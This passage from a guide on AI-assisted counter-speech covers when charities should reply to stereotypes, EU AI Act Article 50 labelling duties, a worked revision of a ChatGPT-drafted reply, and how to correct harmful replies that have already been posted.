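Staying silent is therefore sometimes the right choice, and it leaves other ways to help. The charities also talked about supporting victims and educating bystanders, neither of which requires a reply to the perpetrator. The drawback of silence is that readers see the stereotype go unchallenged. This does little harm if the post is forgotten and has ten views, but more if it is spreading quickly.

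When they wanted to reply, two of the charities would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, and a kinder tone with a young person at risk of radicalisation. One preferred a humorous bot, partly because it feared that bots would repeat lines people mock as feminist talking points. That preference conflicts with the studies in which raters found ChatGPT's jokes offensive or ineffective, so a builder who wants humour should probably have a person write it.

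The charities' views come from one field and one country, and the focus groups did not test a working tool. The views are still useful because they concern decisions that studies of wording leave out. A drafting tool could show the reviewer the post's age, reach and earlier replies beside the draft, and make the "do not reply" button as easy to find and use as the "post" button.

### Disclosure rules in December 2026

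The group of young survivors agreed unanimously that readers should know when a machine has written a reply. Dinkar and colleagues point out that readers may then give the reply less weight. That is a real drawback, but hiding the source to keep that influence would mean deceiving the people the reply is meant to persuade.

In the European Union, disclosure is now partly a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU changed other parts of the timetable shortly before, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that these changes moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties almost untouched. Three of those duties matter for counter-speech:

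- **Telling people that they are dealing with AI.** Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must design them so that people know when they are interacting with one directly. A bot that answers people from its own account probably falls under this rule.
- **Marking text for machines.** Providers must also add marks that software can detect. As Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers older systems too.
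- **Labelling certain published text for readers.** Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A mark that only software can read isn't enough.

Coulter (2026) reports in *Europe starts enforcing AI Act rules* that breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's annual global turnover.

The labelling duty probably covers many replies to stereotypes. The European Commission (2026), in its full guidelines of July 2026, includes the protection of fundamental rights among matters of public interest and counts both opinions and facts as information. One of its examples is a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile, so a short post can qualify. A reply that gives crime figures for migrants under a public post would very likely need a label, but a reply in a small private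 group would not.

There is an exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission interprets this strictly:

- The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, and must at least check its facts. Correcting the spelling or clicking "approve" doesn't count, and nor does a review by another AI system.
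- If an AI system makes substantive changes after the reviewer has signed off, the exception no longer applies.
- Readers should be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

The fact-checkers in the study by Martone and colleagues would probably meet the first condition, because they compared each draft with its sources, but someone who skims 500 drafts a day would not. The case is less clear for replies chosen from a list that people had checked in advance, because nobody would have reviewed whether a reply suited the post it appeared under.

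A label is sensible even where the exception applies, given what the survivors' group wanted. But a label doesn't make a reply harmless, since "The Irish can also be drunkards" insults Irish readers either way. These duties also don't limit how many replies a program may post.

### One reply from draft to release

Suppose a post saying "Native Americans are alcoholics" appeared this morning. Several thousand people have seen it, and nobody has objected. The writer doesn't seem to know any of the readers. A charity decides a reply is worthwhile and asks its program for a draft. The first version below is adapted from a reply that Fraser and colleagues collected from ChatGPT. The later versions and the reviewers' reasons are invented.

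| Version | Text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's unfair to call Native Americans alcoholics, as many other ethnic and cultural groups also struggle with alcoholism. | First draft |
| 2 | It's unfair to call Native Americans alcoholics. | The second half spread the stereotype to other minorities, and "also" conceded that it was true of Native Americans. |
| 3 | It's unfair to call Native Americans alcoholics. Most of them never drink. | Version 2 gave no reason, so the program suggested a fact. |
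| 4 | It's unfair to call Native Americans alcoholics. Being Native American doesn't make anyone an alcoholic. | The reviewer found no source for the claim about drinking, and "never" could refer to a month or a lifetime. |
| 5 | Being Native American doesn't make anyone an alcoholic. | A Native American reviewer thought the first sentence treated an illness as a disgrace. |

The final version names no other group and needs no statistic. It follows the pattern of the earlier reply that gender does not determine driving ability. It is limited because it doesn't address how many Native Americans drink heavily, and a reader who blames poverty instead of ancestry could accept it and still believe the stereotype. If the reviewer later finds a good survey, the charity could add a figure about Native Americans alone, after checking it in the order described earlier.

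The charity then adds a label such as "Drafted with AI, checked by our staff", along with its name and contact details. It posts exactly the text that the reviewer approved. If the program translates or shortens the reply after approval, a person has to check it again.

Sometimes the edits leave nothing worth posting, and the work already done on a draft is no reason to publish it. If the second reviewer had also objected to the last sentence, the charity could have written a new reply by hand or stayed silent.

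### After a harmful reply has gone out

When a reader reports a harmful reply, the charity should first stop the program from posting others like it. The same template or source may have produced the same fault many times, so the charity needs a log of every reply, with its text, its sources, its reviewer and the post it answered. If one reply called the Irish drunkards, someone can search the log for every other reply that connects the Irish with drinking.

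If a posted reply contains a false figure, a visible correction in the same thread is better than silent deletion, which leaves earlier readers with the wrong number. The correction could say: "An earlier reply here said that 9% of these households were poor. We can't find a source for that figure and have withdrawn it." If the correct figure is available, the correction should give it with its source.

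A reply that insults another group should be removed and followed by a short apology that doesn't repeat the insult. An apology such as "We were wrong to suggest that the Irish are drunkards" shows the stereotype to new readers. A better version is "We have removed a reply that was unfair to another group, and we apologise." People who ask what happened should get a full answer in private.

A person should write these messages, because an apology generated by the same program may contain an insult to another group. Removing the reply also leaves the stereotype in the original post unanswered again. The charity can post a better reply if the thread is still active, or leave the thread alone if few people are still reading it. It should also add the bad reply to the errors it plants among the drafts, to test whether its reviewers would catch it next time.
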